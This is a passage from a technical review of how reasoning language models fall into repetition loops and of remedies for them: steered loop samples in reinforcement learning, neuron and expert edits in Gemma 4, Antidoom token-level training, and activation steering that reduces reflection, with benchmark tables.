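> total loss = usual loss + λ × (excess activation of the unwanted language's features)

The excess is how far a feature rises above its average level in text in other languages, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty cut unexpected language switching by more than half in most settings. In one setting, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that switched unexpectedly to Korean fell from 0.36 per cent to zero.

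Penalizing a feature for Korean does the model little harm because English answers rarely need it. The team decided against the same penalty for repetition because the model also uses those features to copy text, and suppressing them could damage its ability to quote a request or reproduce answer options. The team did not test this, but the prediction is reasonable because switching off repetition neurons in the last layers of ordinary models made their translations worse.

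### Steering one response into a loop

Reinforcement learning can only discourage loops that occur in the responses it samples. If one in 1,000 responses loops and training samples eight responses per question, only about 0.8 per cent of questions will produce a loop.

*Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), which describes a model for transcribing documents, gives an independent example. In early training runs at a temperature of 1.0, few responses reached the output limit, and repetition under greedy decoding did not decrease. The developers chose a temperature of 0.8, partly to keep some of these failures in the training samples. Other settings also differed between the runs. Something similar may have happened with Phi-4-reasoning, whose loop rate under greedy decoding did not fall after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning normally samples at random, which produces fewer loops to learn from.

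The Qwen team first tried to steer models into writing better responses for training to reward. This failed because steering could not make a model solve problems that need several exact steps, and it risked teaching the model unnatural prose. Bad responses are easier to produce, and clumsy wording matters less in an example the model learns to avoid. The team therefore used steering to supply the missing loops:

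1. For each question, the current model writes all but one of a group of responses in the normal way.
2. It writes the last response while the software adds the repetition feature to its hidden states at every token, which should make it loop.
3. A reward model scores every response in the group.
4. Training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

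The finished model needs no steering when people use it.

The training method, called DAPO, turns each reward *r* into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response:

> advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose seven normal responses are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the steered one loops and receives 0. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the steered response has an advantage of about −2.65 and each correct response about 0.38. Without the steered response, all eight would probably have been correct, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. DAPO normally replaces such groups, but the team had turned that option off because it slowed training.

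But if a question is so hard that all seven normal responses also receive 0, the loop scores no worse than the rest and every advantage is again zero. In contest mathematics, most models looped more often on hard problems, so the method might give little guidance on the problems where loops are most common. It would still help if the reward model scored a loop below an ordinary wrong answer, but the team does not describe how the rewards treated loops.

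DAPO also applies the same advantage to every token of a response, so penalizing a response for looping also penalizes the sensible text before the loop. Liquid AI's preference training targets only the token that begins the first repeat.

### Repetition rates and benchmark scores

The team tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. For each model, the team ran reinforcement learning twice from a fine-tuned version, once with a steered response in every group and once without. During training, the team measured how often responses to about 10,000 separate prompts ended in endless repetition.

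It plots these rates as curves rather than giving exact numbers. In all three models, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced repetition only slightly. With the steered responses, repetition fell sharply early in training and kept falling to a very low level.

The next table shows scores on six benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), Flores (translation), HellaSwag (everyday common sense), LogiQA (logic), IFEval (following exact instructions), and MGSM (grade-school mathematics in several languages).

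| Model and training | MMLU | Flores | HellaSwag | LogiQA | IFEval | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before | 41.78 | 28.47 | 39.66 | 34.62 | 42.29 | 46.80 |
| 1.7B, ordinary | 41.83 | 29.44 | 39.99 | 36.12 | 40.10 | 46.48 |
| 1.7B, with steered loops | 41.67 | 31.06 | 40.93 | 34.88 | 40.42 | 52.36 |
| 8B, before | 48.40 | 38.18 | 61.02 | 48.00 | 71.04 | 70.12 |
| 8B, ordinary | 48.55 | 38.32 | 60.85 | 47.12 | 70.42 | 70.96 |
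| 8B, with steered loops | 48.40 | 38.74 | 61.97 | 47.12 | 68.96 | 72.40 |
| 30B-A3B, before | 51.75 | 40.91 | 70.16 | 48.12 | 71.98 | 76.56 |
| 30B-A3B, ordinary | 51.43 | 40.87 | 69.53 | 48.38 | 72.29 | 77.64 |
| 30B-A3B, with steered loops | 52.23 | 40.84 | 69.21 | 48.75 | 71.25 | 82.40 |

The clearest gain was on MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, where the three models scored 5.9, 1.4 and 4.8 points higher after training with steered loops than after ordinary reinforcement learning. They may have gained by finishing solutions that would otherwise have ended in a loop, but the team did not count loops on MGSM. Most other differences were small, with some gains and some losses.

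IFEval is the most relevant benchmark for detecting damage to useful copying, because some of its instructions require the model to repeat the request word for word. All three models scored 0.7 to 2.1 points lower on it after training with steered loops than before. Ordinary reinforcement learning also lowered the score in the two smaller models, so the steered loops are not clearly the cause. A separate score for the instructions that require repetition would show whether the steered loops damaged copying.

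The comparison shows that adding loops to the training groups works, but not that the loops had to come from these features. Text with a paragraph pasted in fifty times might have worked just as well, and Liquid AI's penalty on repeated strings nearly eliminated loops without interpretability tools.

### A feature that sustains a loop need not have started it

The Qwen team does not say whether the repetitions arose inside reasoning traces, whether thinking mode was on, or what data it used to fine-tune the models before reinforcement learning. The two examples of harmless copying show only direct answers. The team lists studying features across long chains of thought as future work. Its results therefore concern endless repetition in models from a reasoning family, and this repetition may or may not include reasoning loops.

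Even if the same features are active in reasoning loops, they may become active only after something else has caused the first repeat. *Repetitions are not all alike* found this order of events in Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model. Mahaut and Franzon gave the model the openings of human-written sentences and kept those that led to a loop under greedy decoding. For each one, they also built a prompt that already contained the repeated passage twice. Both prompts produced the same loop, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop started.

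Mahaut and Franzon then estimated how strongly each attention head favoured the token that continues the loop over the most likely alternative. Two heads favoured repetition after both kinds of prompt, but after the natural prompts they contributed little until the second cycle, when there was text to copy and their contribution rose abruptly to its peak. Another head contributed strongly only in the natural loops, and many more contributed a little. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the first few repetitions then activate the shared copying behaviour. They did not test this by switching heads off, so it remains an interpretation of the timing.

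The same could be true of Qwen3. A hard step or a trained habit of rechecking might cause the first repeat, and the repetition features might then keep the loop going. The steering tests can't rule this out. Amplifying a copying signal could start a loop that wouldn't otherwise occur, and suppressing the signal could end a loop regardless of its cause.

An experiment could separate the features' role in starting loops from their role in sustaining them by suppressing the features only until the first repeat in one run and only after it in another. If the features merely sustain loops, the first run should still produce a repeat, and the second should get out of the loop. Semantic loops would need a separate test, because the team selected the features by comparing identical tokens, and the features might stay inactive while a model restates the same doubt in new words.

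## Weight edits against loops in Gemma 4

Steering works only while special software alters a model's hidden states as it writes. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis and colleagues looked for a permanent fix. They changed a few weights in each of four Gemma 4 models (E2B, E4B, 26B and 31B, from smallest to largest), so that anyone can run the edited models with ordinary software.

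### Lists that collapse onto one answer

The study used eight prompts for lists of facts, some short, such as the noble gases, and others long, such as the 88 constellations, the 151 original Pokémon and the 60 episodes of the television series *The Wire*. Each model answered each prompt eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 1,536 tokens.

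Lazaridis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loop. A tight loop is a verbatim loop in which the repeated string is between 5 and 40 tokens long. In a soft loop, the list keeps growing but its entries collapse onto one answer, as in this invented example:

> 41. Scorpius
>
> 42. Scorpius
>
> 43. Scorpius

The text is not strictly verbatim because the number changes, much as in the Gemini user's report about flipping bits.

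The unedited models looped in 51 of 512 responses, and all 51 came from three prompts: one about the constellations and one each about the television series *The Wire* and *Firefly*. The prompt that produced the most loops differed between models. Constellations accounted for 12 of E2B's 13 loops, *Firefly* for 11 of E4B's 14, and *The Wire* for eight of the 26B model's ten.

Thinking mode made little difference to the two smallest models, but the 31B model looped in 13 of 64 responses with thinking on and in one with it off. On *The Wire*, it looped in five of eight runs with thinking on and in none with it off. Five of the 13 loops may be false alarms. They are soft loops on the list of constellations, which the 31B model tends to check letter by letter, ending with "W: (none), X: (none)" and so on. Lazaridis and colleagues found that, in longer runs, their detector wrongly flagged this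 check as a collapsing list. Without those five, the model would still have looped in eight responses with thinking on, compared with one with it off.

### Ranking layers and neurons

To find the layers involved, Lazaridis and colleagues set the output of each layer's attention or feed-forward network to zero, one at a time, at a point inside a loop. They measured how far the probability of the repeated token fell. Within a layer, they then ranked the neurons by a score called gradient times activation. If *a* is a neuron's activation and *z* is the score of the repeated token, the neuron's contribution is roughly

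> a × ∂z/∂a

The second factor is the gradient, which measures how fast *z* rises as *a* rises. The product of the two factors estimates how much *z* would drop if the neuron's activation were zero. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 contributes about 2 points. One calculation gives the estimate for every neuron, whereas testing each one separately would take thousands of runs. The estimate is less accurate than those tests because it assumes that the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero.

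The ranking uses the difference between two averages:

> Δ = average contribution inside the loop − average contribution before the loop

A neuron that always favours capitalised names would contribute about as much before the loop as inside it, so its Δ would be small. Hiraoka and Inui had ranked neurons by how much their activation changed, which also picks out neurons that respond to repetition without promoting it. The gradient helps exclude those neurons. Because the score still describes only one token at a time, Lazaridis and colleagues used it only to choose candidates, then edited those neurons and counted loops in complete responses.

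### What they changed in each model

A neuron in a feed-forward network multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the hidden state. Setting those numbers to zero removes the neuron's contribution, and multiplying them by a negative number reverses its direction.

Silencing three neurons in layer 18 removed most of E4B's loops. In E2B, silencing three neurons in layer 10 reduced the loops from 13 to 4, and the remaining loops repeated different constellations. Reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13, but it lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, by 2.6 points. The final E2B edit multiplies that neuron's output by −0.8 and triples the output of another neuron in layer 12. It also removed all 13 loops, and its largest loss on a valid benchmark was 0.74 points.

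The 31B model needed a much larger edit, which silences 1,062 neurons in layer 36. Lazaridis and colleagues combined the top 1,000 neurons from a loop on *Firefly* with the top 100 from a loop on *The Wire*. Only 38 were in both groups. When they silenced only neurons that ranked highly for both prompts, 9 to 11 of the 13 loops that occurred with thinking on remained. Loops on *Firefly* tend to repeat the title "The Message", and those on *The Wire* tend to repeat "The Detail". Many of these neurons may therefore promote a particular answer rather than repetition in general.

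The 26B model is built differently, with 128 small networks called experts in each layer and a router that picks eight of them for each token. In one looping response, the router picked three particular experts for fewer than 6 per cent of tokens before the loop and more than 60 per cent inside it. The edit switches off those three experts, and switching off five or ten worked no better. Silencing 100 neurons in the network that all tokens share lowered the model's GSM8K score by 34 points.

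The table shows the number of loops in 64 responses before and after each edit.

| Model | Edit | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 7 → 0 | 6 → 0 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 8 → 2 | 6 → 0 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 4 → 1 | 6 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 1 → 1 | 13 → 0 |

Benchmark scores stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, and Lazaridis and colleagues found no statistically detectable losses. Their revised paper drops the general-knowledge test MMLU from this check because the test software had cut answers off after 16 tokens, before most of them gave the letter of the chosen option.

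The 31B model may loop more often than its zeros suggest. With or without the edit, it finished only about three of 24 responses to the three difficult prompts within 1,536 tokens. The detector counts an unfinished response as free of loops, even if the model would have started to loop a little later.

#### The best layer to edit

In E2B's loop on the constellations, the model gives the token "Scor", the beginning of "Scorpius", a probability of 99.997 per cent. Removing the feed-forward output of layer 13 cuts this to 1.7 per cent, and removing the attention output of layer 14 cuts it to almost zero. But editing these layers didn't stop the loops. An edit in layer 15 was worse than no edit, because the model settled on another constellation.

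The neuron whose edit worked is in layer 10, where silencing it changes the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.01 percentage points. Lazaridis and colleagues found it by trying edits in every layer from 8 to 20. They think its small effect adds up over hundreds of tokens and moves the list towards collapse. If so, a neuron can help cause a loop while hardly affecting any single token inside it, and a ranking based on tokens inside the loop will tend to miss such a neuron.

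### New prompts and random edits

Lazaridis and colleagues chose among many edits by counting loops, which favours edits that happen to suit the responses counted. They therefore tested the chosen edits on six new prompts with new random seeds. The number of looping responses fell from 46 to 12 out of 384, mostly because of improvements in E4B, which had 18 of the 46, and in the 31B model.

The one-neuron edit of E2B did much less well. It had removed all 13 loops on the original prompts, but on the new ones it only reduced loops from 6 to 4 of 96, with five disappearing and three new ones appearing. Fewer responses ended by themselves (81 instead of 90), and the average list had about 46 different items instead of 50. There is little sign that the edit's effect on loops carries over to new prompts.

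Lazaridis and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen3.5-4B and on Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. They compared the neuron rankings from different looping responses by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The averages were 0.024 for Qwen and 0.004 for LFM, so different loops in the same model gave almost unrelated rankings. A single loop circuit in that layer therefore seems unlikely, at least one that this score could detect.

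In the LFM experiment, silencing 100 chosen neurons reduced loops from four to one on nine new prompts. As a control, five edits of the same size to random neurons left between one and four loops, so one of them did as well as the chosen edit. With nine prompts, this comparison can't show that the choice of neurons mattered.

Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, ran into the same difficulty with an edit inspired by the Gemma study. The edit removed certain directions from the output of four attention heads in a 122-billion-parameter reasoning model, from which Jha had already removed three quarters of the experts. With the edit, the model solved 81 instead of 71 of the 120 programming problems used to design it, but only 68 instead of 74 of 124 new problems. Stopping a response when it begins to loop and drawing another is much simpler, and it raised the number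 of solved problems from 89 to 104 out of 130 in a separate test that used a presence penalty throughout.

### Doom looping when a fact is missing

Lazaridis and colleagues then gave the models 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, with thinking on, for the three difficult prompts. E2B and E4B still hardly looped after the edits. The two larger models often fell into what the paper calls doom looping, in which a model keeps correcting itself over a fact it cannot recall. In a typical case, the model tries to name the sixth episode of the first season of *The Wire*. It proposes "The Detail", rejects it, starts the list again and reaches the same title. The loop can last for 1,500 to 3,000 tokens. In one response the model wrote "I am looping" and carried on.

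Doom looping is a semantic loop with a particular cause, and it can end in two ways. Sometimes the correction becomes a verbatim loop, in which a sentence rejecting the title repeats until the limit. In other cases, the model keeps rephrasing the same doubt.

The next table shows the outcomes of 48 long responses from each version of the two larger models. "Locked" means a tight or soft loop that ran to the limit, and "endless" means self-correction that ran to the limit without locking. The repetition penalty, where used, was 1.15.

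| Model | Penalty | Locked | Endless | Total doom looping | Ended by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | No | 17 | 17 | 34 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | No | 10 | 29 | 39 | 9 |
| 26B, original | Yes | 13 | 6 | 19 | 29 |
| 26B, edited | Yes | 14 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 31B, original | No | 26 | 6 | 32 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | No | 12 | 26 | 38 | 10 |
| 31B, original | Yes | 13 | 17 | 30 | 18 |
| 31B, edited | Yes | 7 | 19 | 26 | 22 |

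Without a penalty, the edit reduced locked responses in the 31B model from 26 to 12 but increased endless ones from 6 to 26. The 26B model changed in the same direction. The edits mostly turned one kind of failure into another. Feucht and colleagues' work on copying heads suggested this outcome, since models that can no longer copy exactly may paraphrase instead.

The small increases in total doom looping, from 34 to 39 and from 32 to 38, may be due to chance. The 48 responses provide less evidence than 48 independent responses would, because they use the same eight seeds at both lengths and the counts at the two lengths were nearly identical.

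The penalty helped the 26B model a great deal, with or without the edit. In the 31B model, it made a clear difference only together with the edit. But "ended by itself" doesn't mean the list was right, since the penalty may only have made the closing token more likely.

The edit also did some damage that did not show up in the benchmarks. With 4,096 tokens, the original 31B model wrote a complete list of constellations in five of eight runs, after checking the letters W to Z. The edited model did so in one of eight. In the other seven runs, it skipped the check and began doom looping.

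#### Whether semantic loops need another remedy

Lazaridis and colleagues also tried to remove doom looping directly. In the 26B model, they identified experts that became active around phrases such as "Let's try again" and switched those off as well. The late tight loops disappeared, but the model now looped in five of eight runs on the Pokémon prompt, where it had never looped before, getting stuck on Zapdos. They conclude that these experts are used for general checking and that doom looping has no dedicated circuit that an edit could remove.

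One failed edit in one model is weak evidence for that conclusion. An expert is a network of 704 neurons, and a few of those neurons might cause the useless corrections while the others do useful work. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen experts might also have caused loops on the Pokémon prompt.

The missing fact can't be the whole cause either. E2B and E4B presumably know fewer episode titles than the 31B model, yet they never looped on *The Wire* in the short runs and showed no doom looping in the long ones. They may have made up a title and continued. If so, a model starts to doom loop when it can tell that an answer is wrong but can't find the right one. Putting the titles in the prompt would be an easy test of this explanation, because the loops should then disappear.

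Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have lost precise facts when their developers pruned them or distilled them from a bigger model, but they have no direct evidence for this. Jha shows that removing parts of a model can cause loops. The model with a quarter of its experts ended in a verbatim loop on 44 of 120 programming problems, while the full model, compressed in the same way, did so on none. However, those loops were in code, and Jha did not trace them to missing facts.

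If a model can't settle a question, weakening its tendency to copy leaves the question open, and the model will probably continue in other words. A remedy would have to train the model to acknowledge uncertainty and give its best guess. Lazaridis and colleagues propose training of this kind, or an edit that switches on only when a detector finds a loop. The evidence makes this explanation plausible but doesn't establish it, because the edits that failed to stop the self-correction came mainly from loops of repeated titles.

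### Antidoom, a training method for the start of a loop

Liquid AI uses "doom loop" differently, to mean ordinary verbatim repetition. Its remedy, Antidoom, is a training method that changes what the model generates at the point where a loop begins. It produced the large reductions in looping described earlier for LFM2.5-2.6B and Qwen3.5-4B.

Liquid AI attributes loops to self-reinforcement, low temperatures and tokens that training has made too likely, which a model falls back on when it is uncertain. In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common first token of a repeat was "the", which began 11.4 per cent of loops. "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But", the words most associated with reflection, together began only 8.2 per cent, even though "Wait" is the token most often suspected of being overtrained. However, a model may have started repeating its reasoning well before the detector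 finds a repeat.

To collect training examples, the software looks for a passage that occurs at least four times in a row and covers at least 60 characters. The token that starts the second copy becomes the rejected token, and up to 20 plausible alternatives become the chosen tokens. The software also reduces the share of examples whose rejected token is very common, such as "Wait" or "So", because suppressing these tokens too strongly makes the model reason worse.

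The training method comes from *Antislop* (2025), which used it to remove overused phrases. *Jais 3* sets out the formula. For a chosen token with score *z_c* and the rejected token with score *z_r*, let

> Δ = z_c − z_r
>
> loss = w × log(1 + exp(2 − Δ))

The weight *w* is (2 − Δ)/2, limited to values between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the looping token has a score of 8 and its rival a score of 5, so Δ is −3, *w* is 1, and the loss is about 5. Training raises the rival's score and lowers the looping token's until the rival leads by 2 points. At that point *w* is 0 and this term stops pushing the scores apart. A second term penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens.

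The developers of Jais 3 used the same settings for all six of their models. On average, the share of responses with loops fell from 13.8 to 1.2 per cent. It fell from 31.1 to 1.2 per cent in the smallest model and from 5.4 to 1.9 per cent in the largest. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8 per cent of responses at a temperature of 0.1 and in 7.7 per cent at 0.6. Afterwards, the rate was below 2 per cent at every temperature tested.

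Although the training targets one token per loop, it changes weights that the model uses at every position, so it may also have made the model less likely to copy in general. The method used to count loops for these figures can't detect semantic loops.

Results from longer traces are more mixed. In *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, the Hugging Face user jiguack trained Qwen3.5-9B this way and tested a compressed version on 153 MATH-500 problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 72.5 to 86.9 per cent, but 34.0 per cent of responses still looped, down from 57.5 per cent. In 18 responses, the untrained model found the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until it reached the token limit. One of these responses went through the same 228-word cycle 71 times.

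### Weight edits and Antidoom on the same model

Lazaridis and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 prompts that they had not used for choosing the edit or for training. Their edit reversed 100 neurons in layer 12. For Antidoom, they trained one version with early stopping, as Liquid AI recommends, and another on all the training examples. They counted loops with their own detector and with Antidoom's, which also finds longer repeated passages.

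| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, own detector | Loops, Antidoom's detector | GSM8K, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 | 181 | 88.2 |
| 100 neurons reversed | 42 | 104 | 95.2 |
| Antidoom, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 89.8 |
| Antidoom, all examples | 23 | 26 | 15.4 |

Antidoom with early stopping was clearly better at removing repetition than the edit, which removed 111 of the 181 loops but caused 34 new ones. Too much Antidoom training, however, ruined the model's arithmetic. The prompts may have favoured Antidoom somewhat, because they came from the collection Liquid AI assembled for it.

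A response can be unfinished even if no loop is detected. Of the 181 responses that no longer looped after Antidoom with early stopping, only 68 ended on their own. The other 113 ran to the limit of about 4,000 tokens. Some of these may have been making progress on a hard problem, and others may have been correcting themselves without end, like the edited Gemma models, but the detectors can't distinguish the two.

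The result was reversed on Gemma 4 E4B, where the edit of three neurons had reduced the number of loops on the new list prompts but Antidoom left it at 18 of 96, removing four and adding four. E4B rarely looped on Liquid AI's prompts, so there were only 2,076 training examples, compared with 10,777 for Qwen. Few of those prompts probably asked for a long list of names, so Antidoom might do better on E4B with examples of the loops that model actually produces.

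## Steering that reduces reflection and shortens traces

Weight edits and Antidoom target repeated text. Many other studies steer a model away from reflection, usually to save tokens rather than to stop loops. They are still relevant to loops because, on LoopBench, words such as "But" and "Wait" were most common just before the wording began to repeat. If reflection leads models into loops, steering that reduces it should also make loops rarer.

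### A direction for backtracking

To find a direction for reflection, researchers collect hidden states from passages where a model reflects and from comparison text. They average each set and subtract:

> u = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ − (1/m) Σⱼ sⱼ

Here the *rᵢ* are the *n* reflective states and the *sⱼ* are the *m* comparison states. If hidden states had only two numbers, with a reflective average of (5, 2) and a comparison average of (3, 2), *u* would be (2, 0). Adding *u* to the hidden states during generation should make the model reflect more, and subtracting *u* should make it reflect less.

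In June 2025, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* applied this method to three models distilled from R1. The models answered 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the parts of each trace. The labels included uncertainty and backtracking, where the model drops one approach for another. For each behaviour, the reflective set contained up to ten tokens for every passage with that label, including the token just before the passage, where the change of course begins. The comparison set was the full collection of traces.

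The study then estimated how strongly each layer's vector would affect the next token and chose a layer around the middle of each model. It avoided the earliest layers of the Llama model, where the vectors closely resembled the model's representations of particular words.

On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of text in which the model backtracked, and subtracting it reduced that share. The uncertainty vector worked the same way. The study did not count loops, and it cut off every response at 1,000 tokens, so it can't show whether steering helps a long trace end.

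### Average length and loop rate

Most later studies report the average number of tokens, which can fall because looping traces get shorter or because normal traces do. Suppose that 10 of 100 traces loop until they reach a 30,000-token cap and the other 90 average 4,000 tokens. The overall mean is 6,600. A method that shortens the looping traces to 4,000 tokens and leaves the others unchanged cuts the mean by 39 per cent.

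Another method might shorten every normal trace by 40 per cent and leave all ten loops running. The mean length would fall to 5,160, a cut of 22 per cent. This method does nothing about loops, but judged on mean length alone it looks like a weaker version of the first. The median length would help to distinguish them, because it would barely change with the first method and would fall by about 40 per cent with the second.

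Loops also distort accuracy scores, because a trace that loops until it reaches the length cap usually gives no answer and counts as wrong. A method that stops loops can therefore raise a model's score without improving its reasoning.

### Early refinements: SEAL, ASC and Manifold Steering

In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split traces at blank lines and sorted the paragraphs by keyword. A paragraph with "Alternatively", for example, counted as a transition to another approach, and any paragraph without a reflection or transition keyword counted as execution. They subtracted the average hidden state of reflection and transition paragraphs from that of execution paragraphs and added the result to the hidden state at every paragraph break.

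On MATH-500, SEAL raised the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 67.0 to 78.0 per cent and cut its average output from 4,526 to 3,154 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 85.8 to 89.4 per cent, and it used 21 per cent fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues write that SEAL keeps a model from getting trapped in endless rechecking, but their main results include only accuracy and average length.

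Fewer loops could explain much of the gain, because these runs used greedy decoding, under which the 1.5-billion-parameter model loops very often. Xie and colleagues improved the same model's MATH-500 score by about 9 points just by raising the temperature. If SEAL mainly helps by preventing loops, it should improve accuracy less where loops are rare. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tested SEAL on Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 0.6. SEAL saved 18.6 per cent of tokens but lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Both the model and the temperature differed from the earlier runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

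A method called ASC compares whole solutions instead of paragraphs. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, paired 50 of a model's own wordy solutions with short ones from GPT-4o. They subtracted the average hidden state at the end of the wordy solutions from the average at the end of the short ones. In one pair, the wordy solution took 603 tokens to add three polynomials and rechecked every term after finding the answer. The short one took 251 tokens. The short solutions also used more formulas and less English, so the resulting direction combines differences in writing style and in the amount of checking.

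ASC shortened the distilled Llama model's GSM8K traces by 67.43 per cent and slightly improved accuracy. It also halved the length of QwQ-32B's traces on MATH-500. Azizi and colleagues report average lengths rather than loop rates, and they note that some high token counts came from responses that exceeded the token budget. As in the invented example, a few very long traces can account for much of the saving. All their runs also used a repetition penalty of 1.1, which may have prevented some loops even without steering.

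ASC sets its steering strength with a formula that limits how much steering can change the next-token probabilities. *Steer2Edit* (2026) found that this limit was too strict for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, where ASC had practically no effect on length or accuracy.

Manifold Steering is based on the finding that overthinking occupies a small subspace of the possible hidden states. According to the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025), the method keeps only the part of the steering direction that lies in this subspace and discards the rest as noise.

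These methods steer the model away from long reasoning by a fixed amount. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) argues that steering without a defined target can go too far and cause underthinking, where a model reasons less than a problem requires.

### Reflection Steering

In *Reflection Steering* (August 2026), Hu, Wen and colleagues tried to make the steering direction more specific and to apply it less crudely. They also counted repetition loops, which makes their work the most informative for this section.

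They began with the usual difference between the averages of two sets of activations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one set came from prompts that encouraged reflection and the other from prompts that told the model to commit to its steps. For Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, they used text patterns to label reflective steps.

The first refinement removes noise. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which the collected states vary most. If the columns of the matrix *Q* are these directions, the cleaned difference is

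> d₁ = Q Qᵀ u

This keeps the part of *u* along the main directions of variation and drops the rest, which is more likely to be noise from a small sample.

The second refinement separates reflection from reasoning in general. Hu and colleagues average all the collected states, reflective or not, and scale the result to length 1 to get a vector *μ*. They then remove the part of *d₁* that lies along *μ*:

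> d₂ = d₁ − (μ · d₁) μ

If *d₁* were (3, 4) and *μ* were (1, 0), *d₂* would be (0, 4). The final direction *d* is *d₂* scaled to length 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that *μ* is only a rough stand-in for a general reasoning direction. It contains whatever the collected states have in common, including features of ordinary mathematical prose.

The steering itself shrinks what is already present along *d* instead of subtracting a fixed amount:

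> h′ = h − (1 − α)(d · h) d

Setting α to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the whole component. At α = 0.7, a state with a component of 10 along *d* keeps 7, and one with a component of 0.5 keeps 0.35. Subtracting a fixed 3 would also reduce the first component to 7, but it would push the second to −2.5, far from its original value.

Hu and colleagues chose the layers by experiment. A small change in one layer usually grew as it passed through the later ones, so they tested each layer separately on 20 problems. They kept the layers where stronger steering consistently reduced the number of reflective phrases and caused no loops. In the 30-billion-parameter model, 14 of 44 layers met both criteria.

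The table shows this model's results at a temperature of 0.6 with a cap of 32,768 tokens.

| Benchmark | α | Tokens | Correct, per cent | Loops, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 (off) | 4,679 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 0.7 | 3,657 | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 0.3 | 3,292 | 94.6 | 0.2 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 3,439 | 93.5 | 1.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1 (off) | 7,091 | 71.9 | 0.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.7 | 5,605 | 70.4 | 0.0 |
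| GPQA-Diamond | 0.3 | 5,437 | 69.7 | 0.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0 | 5,368 | 68.9 | 0.0 |

At the recommended strength of 0.7, the model used 21.8 per cent fewer tokens on MATH-500 and 21.0 per cent fewer on GPQA-Diamond. The unsteered model never looped, so the whole reduction came from shortening traces that had no loops, and the experiment can't show whether reducing reflection prevents loops. At full strength on MATH-500, steering caused loops in 1.1 per cent of responses, and traces were longer on average than at a strength of 0.3.

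Longer traces also tended to shrink by a smaller percentage. Chance alone would produce the opposite pattern, because an unusually long trace is likely to be followed by a shorter one whether or not the model is steered. The longest traces, which on other models are the most likely to end in loops, therefore seem to be the hardest to shorten by steering.

Hu and colleagues built the direction from 150 of the MATH-500 problems, but results on the other 350 were similar. Across three models and two benchmarks, steering shortened traces by an average of 16.9 per cent. The reduction ranged from 6.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B to 26.4 per cent for QwQ-32B, both on MATH-500. Without steering, QwQ-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 was only 75.6 per cent, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 90.4 per cent for an earlier preview version of the model, so Hu and colleagues' scoring may have missed some correct answers.

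On GPQA-Diamond, leaving out the separation from *μ* more than doubled the reduction in trace length, from 20.9 to 43.4 per cent, but accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.2 per cent, or seven questions out of 198. The direction's overlap with *μ* was small even before the separation. It probably matters so much because every hidden state has a large component along the average, so removing a direction that leans even slightly towards *μ* takes something from every state, reflective or not. Replacing the proportional removal with a fixed push made the traces 27.8 per cent longer. Without the noise removal, the reduction was 15.8 per cent and accuracy hardly changed.

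### VERS and edited explanations

VERS, published in November 2026, builds its steering direction by editing text. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes a hidden state in words and the other rebuilds it from the description.

Vitenko took one of Qwen3-1.7B's traces on a contest problem and found 35 paragraph breaks that came just before a word of doubt such as "Wait" or "But". The descriptions of these hidden states ended with a prediction of the next words, for example "Or perhaps I made a miscalculation?" Vitenko replaced each prediction with one in which the solution simply continues, rebuilt both versions, and subtracted:

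> δ = state rebuilt from the edited text − state rebuilt from the original text

The direction *N* is the average of the 35 differences, each scaled to length 1. During generation, the software scales *N* to be as long as the hidden state and adds it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. The descriptions are no longer needed at that point. Hand-written sentences about checking and continuing might have produced a similar direction without the descriptions, but Vitenko did not test this.

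On the full GSM8K test, VERS saved 45.8 per cent of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. The next table compares it with simpler methods on MATH-500.

| Method | Tokens saved, per cent | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| VERS | 31.3 | −3.05 |
| Difference between average states | 20.1 | −1.45 |
| Prompt asking for a concise solution | 23.9 | −1.75 |
| Random directions of the same length | −7.6 to −5.2 | 0.00 to +0.35 |

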